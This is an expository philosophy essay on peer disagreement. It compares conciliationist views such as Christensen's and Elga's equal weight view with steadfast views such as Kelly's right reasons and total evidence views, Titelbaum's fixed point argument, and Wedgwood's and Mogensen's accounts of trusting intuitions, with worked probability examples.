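# Steadfast views of peer disagreement and the right reasons view

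## What peer disagreement is and why it seems to call for compromise

The problem of peer disagreement is what you should believe once you learn that someone as well informed and as capable as you has reached a different conclusion. It belongs to epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and rational belief. Philosophers took it up in earnest only in this century, and much of their discussion goes back to an example about a restaurant bill in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007).

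You and four friends have finished dinner. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You work out the shares in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43. One friend does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is especially tired or has had more wine than the other, and you are both as sure of your answers as usual. Christensen thinks you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until you find the two answers about equally likely. You would be compromising on how confident to be in each answer, rather than settling on $44, which neither of you has any reason to believe.

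Many philosophers find that verdict obvious. But if the reasons for it hold for a bill, they also seem to hold for free will, abortion and the existence of God, where people stay confident although they know that able people disagree with them. Conciliationism is the view that peer disagreement requires you to move substantially towards your peer's opinion. On steadfast views, you may rationally keep your belief, or most of your confidence in it.

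### Peers, credences and two kinds of evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. People can disagree in their credences without flatly contradicting each other. For example, two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 0.55 and 0.45 disagree, in a slightly artificial sense.

Philosophers use "epistemic peer" in two ways. Feldman and Warfield, in *Disagreement* (2010), give the usual definition, on which peers share all their evidence and are equally able to interpret it. On Elga's definition, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), you count a friend as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Elga argues that if you expect her to be the one in error whenever you disagree, it would be odd to call her a peer, however clever and honest you think she is. Someone can therefore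 be your peer in the usual sense but not in Elga's.

Exact equality in either sense is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) compares it to exact equality of weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but often you cannot tell which is heavier, and for practical purposes you then treat them as if they weighed the same. Disputes in which you have no idea who is better placed may deserve the same treatment as disputes between peers.

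The other distinction is between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim, as the figures on the bill bear on what each person owes. Higher-order evidence is about what your evidence supports or how well you have judged it. In an example from Christensen that involves nobody else's opinion, a doctor works out a dose for a patient and then learns that someone had given her a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such tasks. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she should still get the dose checked, even if she is in the other 1% and her calculation was correct. Conciliationists regard a peer's dissent as weaker evidence of the same kind.

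Steadfast views vary in strength, though Feldman and Warfield point out that nobody defends ignoring peers in every case. On a strong version, someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not change her view at all when a peer disagrees. On a weaker version, she should move toward the peer's view, but less than halfway. Steadfast views also differ over who may stand firm. Some allow only the party who judged the evidence correctly to do so, while others allow both, on the ground that each has a special reason to rely on their own judgement.

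### The symmetry argument

The case for compromise predates the recent literature. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick included the absence of disagreement among the conditions a seemingly self-evident proposition must meet to be as certain as possible. He reasoned that truth is the same for all minds, so if his judgement conflicts with another person's, there is an error somewhere. If he has no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in his own, comparing the two judgements "necessarily reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality". He added a qualification, which later writers often leave out, that the result is not quite suspense of judgement, because the mind alternates between affirming the claim and being neutral about it, though this is still very different from scientific certainty.

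Christensen's version can be put in four steps:

1. If two people reach incompatible answers from the same evidence, at least one of them has made a mistake.
2. Before they started, each would have agreed that, if they ended up disagreeing, either was as likely as the other to be at fault.
3. Nothing has happened since to favour one side. You now find your own reasoning convincing, but you knew in advance that you would, and that your peer would find hers convincing too.
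4. So you should still think the two mistakes equally likely, and set your confidence to match.

The first step holds for a restaurant bill, where two different answers cannot both be right. For credences, it needs the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to a given proposition. Christensen finds that thesis attractive but does not think the argument depends on it. Even if rationality allows a range of responses, a large difference between two people's credences is some evidence that one of those credences is outside that range.

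Philosophers mostly dispute the third step. Christensen gives the example of two watches of the same make with equally good records, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. You have no reason to trust one more just because it is on your wrist. A steadfast philosopher has to find a symmetry breaker, something that favours one side. Thomas Kelly, in his right reasons view, proposes the fact that one party has read the evidence correctly.

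The equal weight view, the strongest common form of conciliationism, generalizes the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia breaks it into three claims: a peer's dissent gives you a reason to think you are mistaken; that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right; and any grounds for discounting your peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement.

An example from Christensen suggests that a peer's view deserves equal weight, and not merely some weight. You and a colleague are doctors considering two possible diagnoses. You put 0.65 on the first and 0.35 on the second, and she does the reverse. Suppose you know from long experience that her reasoning is slightly more reliable than yours. Then you should treat the patient according to her diagnosis, which means you should have moved more than halfway towards her view. If her slight advantage takes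 you past the midpoint, it is hard to see why you should stop short of it when the two of you are equally reliable. On the simplest reading, giving equal weight means averaging. In Croce's example in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, peers with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 should both end at 0.6. Elga resists averaging as a general rule, since you may trust a person's arithmetic more than her ethics. On his formulation, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking the issue through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances. If you thought beforehand that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of disagreements that arise in hot weather, and it is hot, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken now.

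The third claim is Independence, and the other two have little force without it. You may discount your friend's answer because she has drunk too much, or because you checked your sum and she did not. You may discount a mother's view that her son is the best violinist in the school, because you know how parents are. You may not reason that the share is $43, that she says $45, and that she must therefore be wrong. Sidgwick had this idea as well. In *Further on the Criteria of Truth and Error*, an essay that a 2000 collection of his work includes, he allowed a philosopher to blame the other party only if he could "prove independently" that the other's faculty was inferior. Elga adds that if you could favour yourself without such proof, you could come to think yourself the better judge just by counting disagreements. (If your friend had announced a share larger than the whole bill you could surely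 dismiss it, and how Independence allows for that is a further question.)

### A worked example

Suppose you and a peer answer the same yes/no questions. Each of you is right 80% of the time, and your errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on a question you get wrong than on one you get right.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| You right, peer wrong | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
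| You wrong, peer right | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Both wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

You disagree when exactly one of you is right, which happens 0.16 + 0.16 = 32% of the time. Given that you disagree, the probability that you are right is 0.16/0.32, so your confidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If she had agreed, it should have risen to 0.64/0.68, about 0.94.

The one-half probability does not depend on the 80% figure. If each of you is right with probability *p*, the two kinds of disagreement each have probability *p*(1 − *p*). Two people who are each right 99% of the time will disagree on only about 2% of questions, but when they do, each is as likely to be wrong as the other. Christensen makes the same point about the bill, that a record of 99% gives you virtually no reason to favour your own answer if your friend's record is as good.

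When you disagree, your chance of being right is one half only if you are equally reliable. If you were right 80% of the time and she only 70%, you would be right in about 63% of your disagreements. Your errors don't have to be independent. Suppose you are each right 80% of the time, but you trained together and tend to make the same mistakes, so that you are both right on 75% of questions. Then you disagree on only 10% of them, but each of you is still right in half of those. Independence affects how often you disagree and how much agreement should reassure you. The yes/no format also matters, because it guarantees that one of you is right when you disagree, whereas in arithmetic you can both be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two students who were each right in 40% of their past disputes, with neither right in the other 20%. Each should be less than 50% confident of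 being right in a new dispute.

On questions that both people are very likely to get right, the equality has to be close to exact. In its 2024 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, but who is also 95% sure that if Taylor denied it, Taylor would be wrong. The arithmetic above rules this out if both estimates draw on the same information and the equality is strict, but a small difference in reliability allows it. If one person is right with probability 0.999, the other with probability 0.981, and their errors are independent, the first should be about 95% confident of being right when they disagree. "Roughly as good as me" may therefore be too weak a premise when you are nearly certain of the claim.

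The calculation also assumes that 80% is the right figure for you on this question, even after you have gone through the evidence. But a success rate averages over easy and hard questions. If you see that the evidence strongly supports "yes", you seem to have more to go on than your average. Under Independence, you may not use that extra information against your peer, and Elga acknowledges how much depends on this restriction. Without it, you could also take account of your detailed reasoning, and his view would only advise you to update on everything you have learned. So the arithmetic alone does not establish the equal weight view, because it shows what follows from equal reliability only once you accept Independence.

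### Why many look for an alternative

One worry about compromise is that it leads to scepticism. If you count many of your acquaintances as peers on some tricky question, they probably hold a wide range of positions on it. If you give each position equal weight, each looks unlikely to be right, including your own. You would then have to suspend judgement on most of philosophy, politics and religion. Elga raises this problem against his own view and calls such widespread suspension of judgement "spinelessness". Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, thinks that any philosopher who is not a sceptic about philosophy must allow that one can be justified in accepting a thesis that equally qualified people reject.

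Christensen largely accepts the consequence but denies that it is so bad. Peers agree on most of mathematics, science and everyday belief. Disagreement is common where evidence is thin or people are poor at weighing it, and he argues that low confidence is appropriate there. He applies this to his own article. If half of his philosophical peers read it carefully and remain unconvinced, and he has no independent reason to think they are at fault, he should be less sure of it. People may still defend their theories, and their overconfidence may even help inquiry, but that does not make it rational.

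Elga instead denies that the people who disagree with you about such matters are usually your peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment, and the place of rights in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. So even after setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be the one in error. This means Beth is not her peer in Elga's sense. An objector may say that Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as a single disputed question. Elga answers that once Ann sets aside so much of her outlook, there is no longer a fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be, and the equal weight view does not determine how she should respond.

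This reply works only with Elga's definition of a peer. Beth may still have all of Ann's evidence and be just as intelligent and fair-minded, so the reply doesn't help a conciliationist who uses the more usual definition. It also implies, awkwardly, that you should defer most to people who already agree with you on related questions. Elga accepts this, and adds that people who share much of an outlook should still give way to each other far more than they do. Christensen's answer seems more straightforward, though it will satisfy only those who can accept having few firm opinions in philosophy. Steadfast views may not avoid this problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a reason for preferring your own opinion to one peer's may not be enough when your opinion is a minority view among many, as most controversial opinions are.

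The other worry is that conciliationism undermines itself. Able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its defenders should lose confidence in it. Littlejohn (2014) states this objection but rejects it. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (circulated 2007, published 2010), Elga argues that the trouble is worse than lost confidence, because the view gives incoherent advice. He compares it to a consumer magazine that rates both toasters and other consumer magazines. If it recommends one toaster, and also recommends following a rival magazine that recommends a different one, nobody can follow both recommendations. Brian Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* presses a similar charge against the equal weight view in particular. Since peers dispute the view and no greater expert endorses it, you should give it a credence below 1. But suppose you divide your credence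 between the equal weight view and a rival on which you may stay at 0.9 about the bill. It is then unclear why you should go all the way to 0.5, as the equal weight view still requires.

Elga's solution is to conciliate about everything except disagreement itself. This looks like special pleading, and he imagines a reader making a similar complaint to *Consumer Reports*, which in his story has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. He replies that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to be dogmatic about its own correctness, since otherwise it could recommend following a different rule. Critics still find the exemption arbitrary. It is also a little embarrassing, because a conciliationist who stands firm against peers on this question is doing what steadfast philosophers say people may do on others.

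Other conciliationists see no need for an exemption. Littlejohn would concede nothing to the objection, because a person can suspend judgement about whether conciliationism is true and still split the difference over restaurant bills, just as people follow many rules they have no theory about. Christensen points out that the same problem affects principles almost nobody would give up. Suppose you have thought casually about something for ten minutes, and then learn that a thousand people, most of them much better informed, have studied it at length and independently concluded that you are wrong. Surely you should drop your belief. Yet if a thousand such people rejected the principle that you should defer in cases like this, the principle would require you to drop it too. A view can be true even if, in some circumstances, nobody could reasonably believe it.

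Dixon renewed the objection in *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024), and *More Hope for Conciliationism* replies to it. Weintraub notes in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* (2023) that many other views about the significance of disagreement face the same charge to some degree, so anyone who thinks that peers should sometimes change your mind can't safely rely on it. The objection also doesn't identify a flaw in the symmetry argument. Someone who gives up the equal weight view because peers reject it still has to explain why his own calculation of the bill deserves more trust than his friend's.

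## The right reasons view

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly holds that the symmetry between peers is broken by how well each has reasoned on this occasion. If you have read the evidence correctly, you may keep your belief after a peer rejects it, and keeping it may be the only reasonable response. Your peer misread the evidence and should have held a different opinion even before you met. Philosophers call this the right reasons view. Some defenders of standing firm, including David Enoch, reject it.

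### Kelly's arguments of 2005

Kelly argues that the economist Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem does not apply to peers who disagree about the same evidence. The theorem seems to show that reasonable people cannot agree to disagree. It states that people will not knowingly hold different opinions on a question if they meet three conditions. They revise their credences by Bayesian conditionalization, the standard rule for taking in new evidence. They have the same prior probabilities, the credences they start from before getting the evidence. And their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In Kelly's view, having common priors amounts to agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show, and peers who disagree about the same evidence have no such agreement.

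Kelly seems to be right about the theorem, though his diagnosis fits some disputes better than others. Two diners who calculate different shares of a bill probably don't have different priors. The theorem doesn't cover them because one of them has made a mistake and so broken the updating rule. The insight behind the theorem is that another person's opinion can be a sign of evidence you lack. Kelly accepts this, but he asks what her opinion is worth once you have seen all the evidence she has.

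According to the symmetry argument, your peer's judgement is worth as much as your own. Kelly thinks this begs the question. The two of you were equally qualified beforehand, but one of you has since misjudged the evidence, and that is clearly relevant to whose judgement deserves trust. You can think that your peer has made a mistake and still regard her as a peer, just as a chess player can decisively beat an opponent of equal skill. You only have to assume that you did better this time. Kelly admits that it is often hard to know who did better.

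The comparison with chess explains how someone can remain your peer after making a mistake. It is less helpful for deciding what to believe, because both chess players can see who won. When peers disagree, each thinks she has judged the evidence better, and no one tells them who is right.

Kelly also doubts that actual dissent should trouble you more than merely possible dissent. His example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already decided what to put in them. Philosophers have long divided into One-Boxers and Two-Boxers. If a tyrant killed all the One-Boxers, everyone left would agree, but the case for taking two boxes would be no stronger. He then imagines a world with no tyrant and the same arguments as ours, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to find one-boxing more convincing. Kelly finds it very doubtful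 that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here, since she can see that able people might easily have dissented. In his view, she should worry about the strength of the reasons they would have had. He adds that hardly any philosopher doubts that other people have minds, yet no one treats this agreement as an objection to the sceptic's arguments.

This is perhaps Kelly's weakest argument. The tyrant's consensus is worthless as evidence because the killings had nothing to do with the merits of the arguments, and Kelly stipulates that the agreement in the other world has no deep explanation. Ordinarily, if many able people examine an argument independently and all find it convincing, that is some reason to think it is good. Actual dissent also gives you information that possible dissent does not. Your friend could always have got a different answer to a sum, but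 the chance that you are wrong goes up only when she actually gets one.

Kelly also argues that counting a peer's belief alongside the evidence behind it may be double-counting. An insurer that knows little about a driver should consider that she is a teenager, because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If the insurer knew all the facts about how recklessly she drives, her age would add nothing. Statisticians say that those facts "screen off" her age. A peer's belief may likewise stand in for evidence you lack and become irrelevant once you have that evidence. Your peer does not count her own belief in the claim as a reason to believe it, so it would be awkward for you to count it as one.

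Kelly does not regard this argument as decisive. The insurer in the example knows how the teenager drives, whereas you have only your own reading of the evidence, which may be mistaken. A second reading by someone equally good is a check on yours. Kelly grants that your peer's belief is evidence about what the evidence supports, and doubts only that it is also evidence about the disputed claim. But it is hard to accept the first without the second, because if you become less sure that the figures on the bill support $43, you should presumably become less sure that $43 is correct.

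Finally, Kelly supposes that opinions do count as evidence. You believe a hypothesis because the evidence supports it, and your peer misreads the same evidence and rejects the hypothesis. Once you learn of each other's opinions, you both have the original evidence plus two opposing opinions. If those opinions get equal weight, Kelly argues, the hypothesis should still be more probable than not, because the original evidence still supports it.

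An example with odds makes the idea easier to see, although it goes further than Kelly, who says only that the hypothesis stays more probable than its negation. Suppose the evidence puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis, a credence of 0.8, and you and your peer are each right 80% of the time. Either opinion, taken as separate evidence, should then shift the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Your opinion raises them to 16 to 1, your peer's opposing opinion lowers them back to 4 to 1, and your credence is still 0.8.

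A critic will say that multiplying by 4 again for your own opinion is also a kind of double-counting, because you formed that opinion by weighing the evidence, and that weighing already gave you the odds of 4 to 1. Without that step, your peer's dissent takes the odds from 4 to 1 to even, which is a credence of 0.5, in line with the equal weight view. The sum also assumes the opening odds of 4 to 1, which your peer disputes. If her dissent leaves you thinking it equally likely that the evidence supports 0.8 and that it supports 0.2, your credence should again be 0.5.

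### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly gave up part of this position. He imagines a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture, recognizes that the proof is sound, and becomes practically certain of the result. She shows it to several colleagues, making sure they don't influence each other, and all of them declare it unsound. They are wrong, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. If all their verdicts together should lower her confidence, the first should have lowered it a little, because otherwise she could remain as confident after each verdict as she was before it.

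In 2005 Kelly doubted that a peer's opinion bears on the disputed claim itself when you already have all her evidence. He now thinks it usually does. He therefore rejects the strict right reasons view, on which a person who has read the evidence correctly may give a peer's dissent no weight. He still holds that what you should believe depends partly on what the original evidence supports, so the peer who read it correctly need not change her view as much as the one who misread it. He also still holds that your own assessment of the disputed evidence can justify favouring your side, which Independence forbids. His resulting position is the total evidence view, on which the original evidence and the peers' opinions both count.

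Two of his cases against the equal weight view show the difference. In one, the peers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that the first peer should lower their credence, and even that the second should raise theirs somewhat, but he finds it implausible that they should move equally far. In the other case, the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer is at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. On the equal weight view, it seems reasonable for them to split the difference at 0.8, although both have misread the evidence. Kelly thinks this makes rational belief too easy to achieve.

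He also now calls it "mistaken" to think that two opposed opinions cancel exactly. In the first case, he thinks the peer at 0.2 should end up between 0.2 and 0.5, because adding the two opinions increases the proportion of the total evidence that favours agnosticism. That is a little puzzling, since two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other normally leave your confidence unchanged. He has a better reason in the case of the proof, where he points out that giving a peer's dissent no weight would mean treating it as certain that she made the mistake.

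The view has no general formula for how much each kind of evidence counts. If your friend says that each person's share of the bill is $450, more than the whole bill, you should give her opinion almost no weight, because you can see the figures. If the two of you add ten three-digit numbers in your heads as someone calls them out, and you get 5,863 and 5,883, you should split the difference, because neither of you still has the numbers. Large numbers of peers can outweigh the original evidence, but only if they reached their opinions independently. Counting heads would greatly overstate the evidence in a case Kelly cites from G. A. Cohen, who observed that philosophers of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths if they trained at Oxford, and mostly rejected it if they trained at Harvard.

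Elga objected that anyone who favours her own side could come to think herself the better judge just by counting disagreements. Kelly agrees that this would be absurd as a general policy, but the total evidence view does not require it, since in some disputes the view implies that you are probably the one in error. He also thinks you may sometimes demote a peer because of how she argues. Suppose a student impresses you at the first meeting of a seminar but defends her views with flimsy arguments for the rest of the term. You may reasonably conclude that you overrated her, provided that the arguments really are flimsy and you are not just too dogmatic to see their merits.

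Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that the equal weight view does not discard the original evidence. The view concerns how to respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's dissent, and should not be expected to correct every earlier mistake. The peer who correctly started at 0.2 and moved to 0.5 has responded well throughout. The peer who came down from 0.8 to 0.5 has responded well to the disagreement but is still misreading the original evidence, so his credence is not fully rational. The same is true of the two peers who meet at 0.8.

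This raises the question of how the same credence can be rational for one person and not for another when both know the same facts. Christensen answers that the same opinion can bear differently on different people. If you work out that the answer is 43, the fact that you got 43 gives you no further reason for confidence, because you can't use your own reaction to check itself. Learning that a reliable friend also got 43 does give you further reason. A bystander who knew the evidence and both opinions could let the opinions offset each other, and should end up below 0.5, as Kelly says. The peer who began at 0.2 can add only the other peer's disagreement, which should move her to 0.5.

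In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Cohen focuses on the evidence available to the better reasoner. Everyone agrees that how you should revise your credence depends only on what your evidence supports. Cohen thinks you should split the difference with your peer if her credence is as rational as yours, while Kelly says you need not do so if hers is irrational. But if you can't determine from your evidence whether her credence is rational, its rationality cannot affect how you should revise yours.

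Kelly would say that you do have something to go on. When you believe something because you recognize that the evidence supports it, you are justified in thinking that it does, and your peer, who mistakenly thinks the evidence supports her view, has a weaker justification. Cohen answers that recognizing something involves knowing it, and after a peer disagrees you presumably no longer know that you were right. You can be better justified in trusting your thermometer than your friend is in trusting hers without being justified in thinking yours is the better one, since you may have no idea how hers is working. This seems a serious difficulty for Kelly, whose view requires that you keep at least some of your insight into the evidence after the disagreement. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether you do.

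Cohen is less sure about the peer who erred, hence the "almost" in his title. All of that peer's evidence seems to support 0.2, including the other peer's opinion. If so, that peer should move to 0.2, while the one who read the evidence correctly should move to 0.5. Cohen admits that this may seem odd, but explains that only the better reasoner has received misleading evidence. He also tentatively suggests that 0.5 could be rational for both, since each has reason to think himself generally rational.

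### Titelbaum's argument from akrasia

While Kelly moved towards compromise, Titelbaum defended the stricter view with a new argument in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015). The argument starts from the widely held view that akrasia is irrational, where akrasia means having an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it.

1. No situation rationally permits you to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in your situation.
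2. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that rationality requires you to believe something but also permits you to think it forbids that belief.
3. If you go along with that permission and drop the belief, you lack something rationality requires. If you keep the belief, you are akratic. Either way you are not fully rational, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So it is never rational to think that rationality forbids a belief that it in fact requires.
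5. The same holds for other mistakes about what rationality requires, including its requirements in situations other than your own. Titelbaum calls this the Fixed Point Thesis: mistakes about the requirements of rationality are themselves mistakes of rationality.
6. What a given body of evidence requires you to believe is a matter of this kind. So a peer's dissent cannot make it rational to adopt a false view of what your shared evidence required, and whichever of you read it correctly should stand firm.

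The thesis covers only truths a person could know a priori (without relying on experience). It can be rational to be mistaken about what is in your evidence, but not about what that evidence would support.

Steps 2 to 4 are hard to fault if you accept step 1. Step 5 needs more support, which Titelbaum provides by asking what rules could make such mistakes rational. Suppose there were a rule that you should believe whatever a trustworthy source tells you, and such a source told you that rationality forbids believing anything on testimony. If you followed the rule, you would hold a belief on testimony while thinking that rationality forbids it, which is akratic. Adding an exception for testimony that contradicts the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because several rules that each have such an exception can still undermine one another.

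Step 6 is open to doubt. The thesis forbids false beliefs about what rationality requires, but someone who goes to 0.5 after a disagreement may only have become unsure about this, without believing anything false. Titelbaum extends the thesis to milder mistakes than the one in step 4, but a conciliationist can insist that being unsure whether you reasoned well is not a mistake. The conciliationist can add that what rationality requires may change when the dissent comes in. If it required confidence beforehand and 0.5 afterwards, someone who believes that it did is neither akratic nor mistaken.

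Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, argues against the thesis itself. She gives three plausible claims that cannot all be true if rationality is consistent: its requirements apply to everyone in every situation, it forbids akrasia, and it is possible to be rationally mistaken about any subject, including rationality. Titelbaum rejects the last. To explain why rationality should be an exception, he says that everyone has a priori justification for the truth about its requirements, and that no empirical evidence can ultimately defeat this justification. Field sees no reason to believe that. Recent defenders of a priori justification mostly allow that other evidence can defeat it. The requirements are also not too obvious to doubt, since philosophers disagree about whether you should believe that a lottery ticket will lose, and about how to respond to peers.

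Field's criticism is persuasive against that explanation, but the argument in steps 1 to 4 does not use the explanation. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must still deny that akrasia is always irrational, deny that the requirements of rationality apply to everyone, or accept that rationality sometimes makes inconsistent demands. Field acknowledges that these options are unattractive. The last option would greatly weaken the right reasons view, because if a peer's misleading dissent can put you in a dilemma where every response is flawed, then standing firm is flawed too.

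### Whether the view gives usable advice

Another objection is that the right reasons view tells you to stand firm if you reasoned well, but both parties think they did. Philosophers often support this objection with the example of a pilot flying alone who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. She then learns that at her altitude she may well be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. This new information has nothing to do with fuel, and her calculation is still correct. The strict view apparently allows her to fly on as confident as before. But a pilot whose reasoning was impaired would find her wrong answer just as convincing, and if she tried to follow the same advice, she might run out of fuel.

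The pilot is in much the same position as the doctor who learns she has been drugged. Christensen points out that such a warning matters only to the person it is about, not to someone else working on the same problem.

Defenders of right reasons reply that being rational differs from being able to tell that you are rational. Kelly points out that nothing alerts you when you misjudge the evidence, and doubts that any plausible theory could guarantee that careful reflection would reveal the mistake. Titelbaum says that he is evaluating states of mind, not prescribing what people should do. Conciliationists sometimes need the same distinction. Cohen says that the peer who misread the evidence should move to 0.2, but concedes that this person is in no position to know that 0.2 is correct.

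This is a good answer to the complaint that people cannot always follow the rule. It is less convincing about the pilot, because the warning about oxygen is part of her evidence, and she seems reckless if she ignores it, however good her arithmetic was. The total evidence view can accept this. Kelly says that a person who reasons flawlessly while drunk should still be less confident in her conclusion, and the same should hold for the pilot. In a dispute between peers, though, the total evidence view lets the better reasoner keep more of her confidence than the other may, and each will usually think that she is the better reasoner.

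## Trusting your own judgement first: Wedgwood and Enoch

Kelly's symmetry breaker favours only the person who read the evidence correctly. Ralph Wedgwood and David Enoch look for one that either party can use, and both start from self-trust. You can't check your memory or reasoning without relying on some of your faculties, so unless everyone should be a sceptic, you must be entitled to rely on them before you have evidence that they are reliable. You also need them to judge anyone else's reliability. It is less clear that this entitlement gives you a reason to favour your own view over a peer's.

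### Wedgwood's fundamental trust

Wedgwood's *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010) begins with the worry that if moral questions have answers that hold for everyone, then many people are wrong about them, perhaps because their culture or upbringing misled them without their noticing. Such influences, the demons of the title, may have misled you too.

His answer depends on how intuitions lead to beliefs. You have a moral intuition when a verdict strikes you as true without your having inferred it from anything. Suppose it strikes you as wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. You can go straight from that intuition to the belief that pushing him is wrong. A friend's opposite intuition can affect your thinking only through your belief that she has it, and you then have to decide what that shows.

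Wedgwood thinks this difference matters because what you may rationally believe depends on your own mental states. He argues that you may form beliefs "directly on the basis of" your current intuitions, even if you have no independent reason to think them reliable. He calls this fundamental trust. You cannot trust your friend's intuitions in this way, because you cannot base a belief directly on them, and rationality cannot require the impossible.

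Wedgwood accepts that learning of a disagreement may rationally lower your confidence, but he denies that you have to suspend judgement. As Feldman and Warfield summarize his position, each of two peers can rationally be more confident in her own view than in the other's. The argument applies beyond morality, because your perceptual experiences and apparent memories also guide your thinking directly in a way that other people's do not. Wedgwood concludes that the problem he began with is about disagreement in general. He returned to the moral case in *Moral Disagreement among Philosophers* (2014) and *Moral Disagreement and Inexcusable Irrationality* (2019), but his critics have mostly discussed the 2010 argument.

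In *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, Michael Huemer considers a closely related position, on which an experience can be better evidence for the person who has it than for anyone else. An obvious challenge to this position is "What is so special about you?" Huemer compares the ethical egoist, who can reply that nobody is special and that everyone should serve their own interests. The epistemological egoist can likewise say that everyone should believe their own intuitions. This answers the charge of vanity, but the parallel is imperfect, because two people's interests can differ, while the truth about the footbridge is the same for both and both are trying to find it.

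Wedgwood's premise about direct guidance is plausible, but it doesn't obviously support his conclusion. A doctor's impression that a patient looks healthy guides her directly, while a blood test affects her thinking only through her beliefs about the laboratory, yet she should often trust the test more. Wedgwood can reply that she has evidence that the laboratory is reliable, but you also need evidence about someone to have reason to regard her as a peer. His better reply is that in ethics this evidence is not independent of your intuitions, since you probably think your friend is a good judge of moral questions because her verdicts usually seem right to you.

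### Mogensen's argument from parity

Mogensen replies to Wedgwood in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. He considers what he calls brute conflicts in intuition, where a case strikes two people differently although neither is ignorant or irrational. These are not peer disagreements in the usual sense, because each person has an intuition that the other lacks, and neither need regard the other as equally reliable. Mogensen argues that both should normally suspend judgement. His main premise is that, other things being equal, learning of another person's moral intuition gives you as strong an initial reason for belief as having the intuition yourself.

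He points out that Wedgwood's argument depends on the difference between having an intuition and knowing that someone has it, not on whose intuition it is. If you could base a belief directly on your friend's intuition, you would be justified in doing so. If you merely remember an intuition of your own, it should count for nothing unless you have independent evidence that your past intuitions were reliable.

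Mogensen thinks this second consequence is wrong. In a variant of the trolley problem called the Loop Case, you can turn the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, and it will stop only because it hits one person on the loop. Suppose you consider the case carefully and it seems permissible to turn the trolley. After a cigarette break, you read the description again with equal care, and now turning it seems wrong. You have no reason to think your second reaction is better than your first. Mogensen says you should suspend judgement, whereas Wedgwood's view apparently allows you to side with whichever intuition you have now.

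A defender might say that the change of mind shows that your intuitions are unreliable, since either the earlier one or the later one must be mistaken. But at least one intuition must also be mistaken when yours conflicts with someone else's, and Wedgwood does not think every such conflict requires you to suspend judgement. The doubt is also confined to the Loop Case. Discovering a fault in your general way of judging such cases would make you unsure about the footbridge too, but changing your mind about the Loop Case need not.

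Wedgwood gives an example that supports the other side. Suppose you learn that you will one day find it admirably tough-minded for the police to torture suspects. You would surely conclude that your moral sensibility will deteriorate, and you would not become less opposed to torture. Mogensen agrees, but explains this without giving your present intuition any special authority. You know a good deal about your present state of mind and can rule out many sources of bias in it, but you have no idea what will happen to you before you come to approve of torture. In the Loop Case, by contrast, you know that nothing relevant happened between the two readings.

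If you give your past and future intuitions the same initial trust as your present ones, you might still deny that trust to other people's intuitions because they are not yours. Mogensen tests this reason with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. You are dying, and surgeons will transplant half of your brain into another body. You know that the resulting person will remember your life and will find it permissible to turn the trolley in the Loop Case. The surgeons may also transplant the other half into a second body. On a common view of personal identity, you survive if there is one such successor but not if there are two, since they cannot both be you. So if only your own intuitions deserved this trust, learning that the second transplant had also succeeded would take away your reason to believe that turning the trolley is permissible, which Mogensen finds bizarre.

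Mogensen also considers the suggestion that psychological connection matters instead of strict identity. Such connections come in degrees, and believing what someone tells you creates a slight one. On this view, a listener who gullibly accepted a stranger's assertions would gain ever better reasons to accept more of them, just by staying gullible. He rejects this suggestion too and, seeing no other natural candidate, concludes that the trust you give to your own intuitions extends to everyone's.

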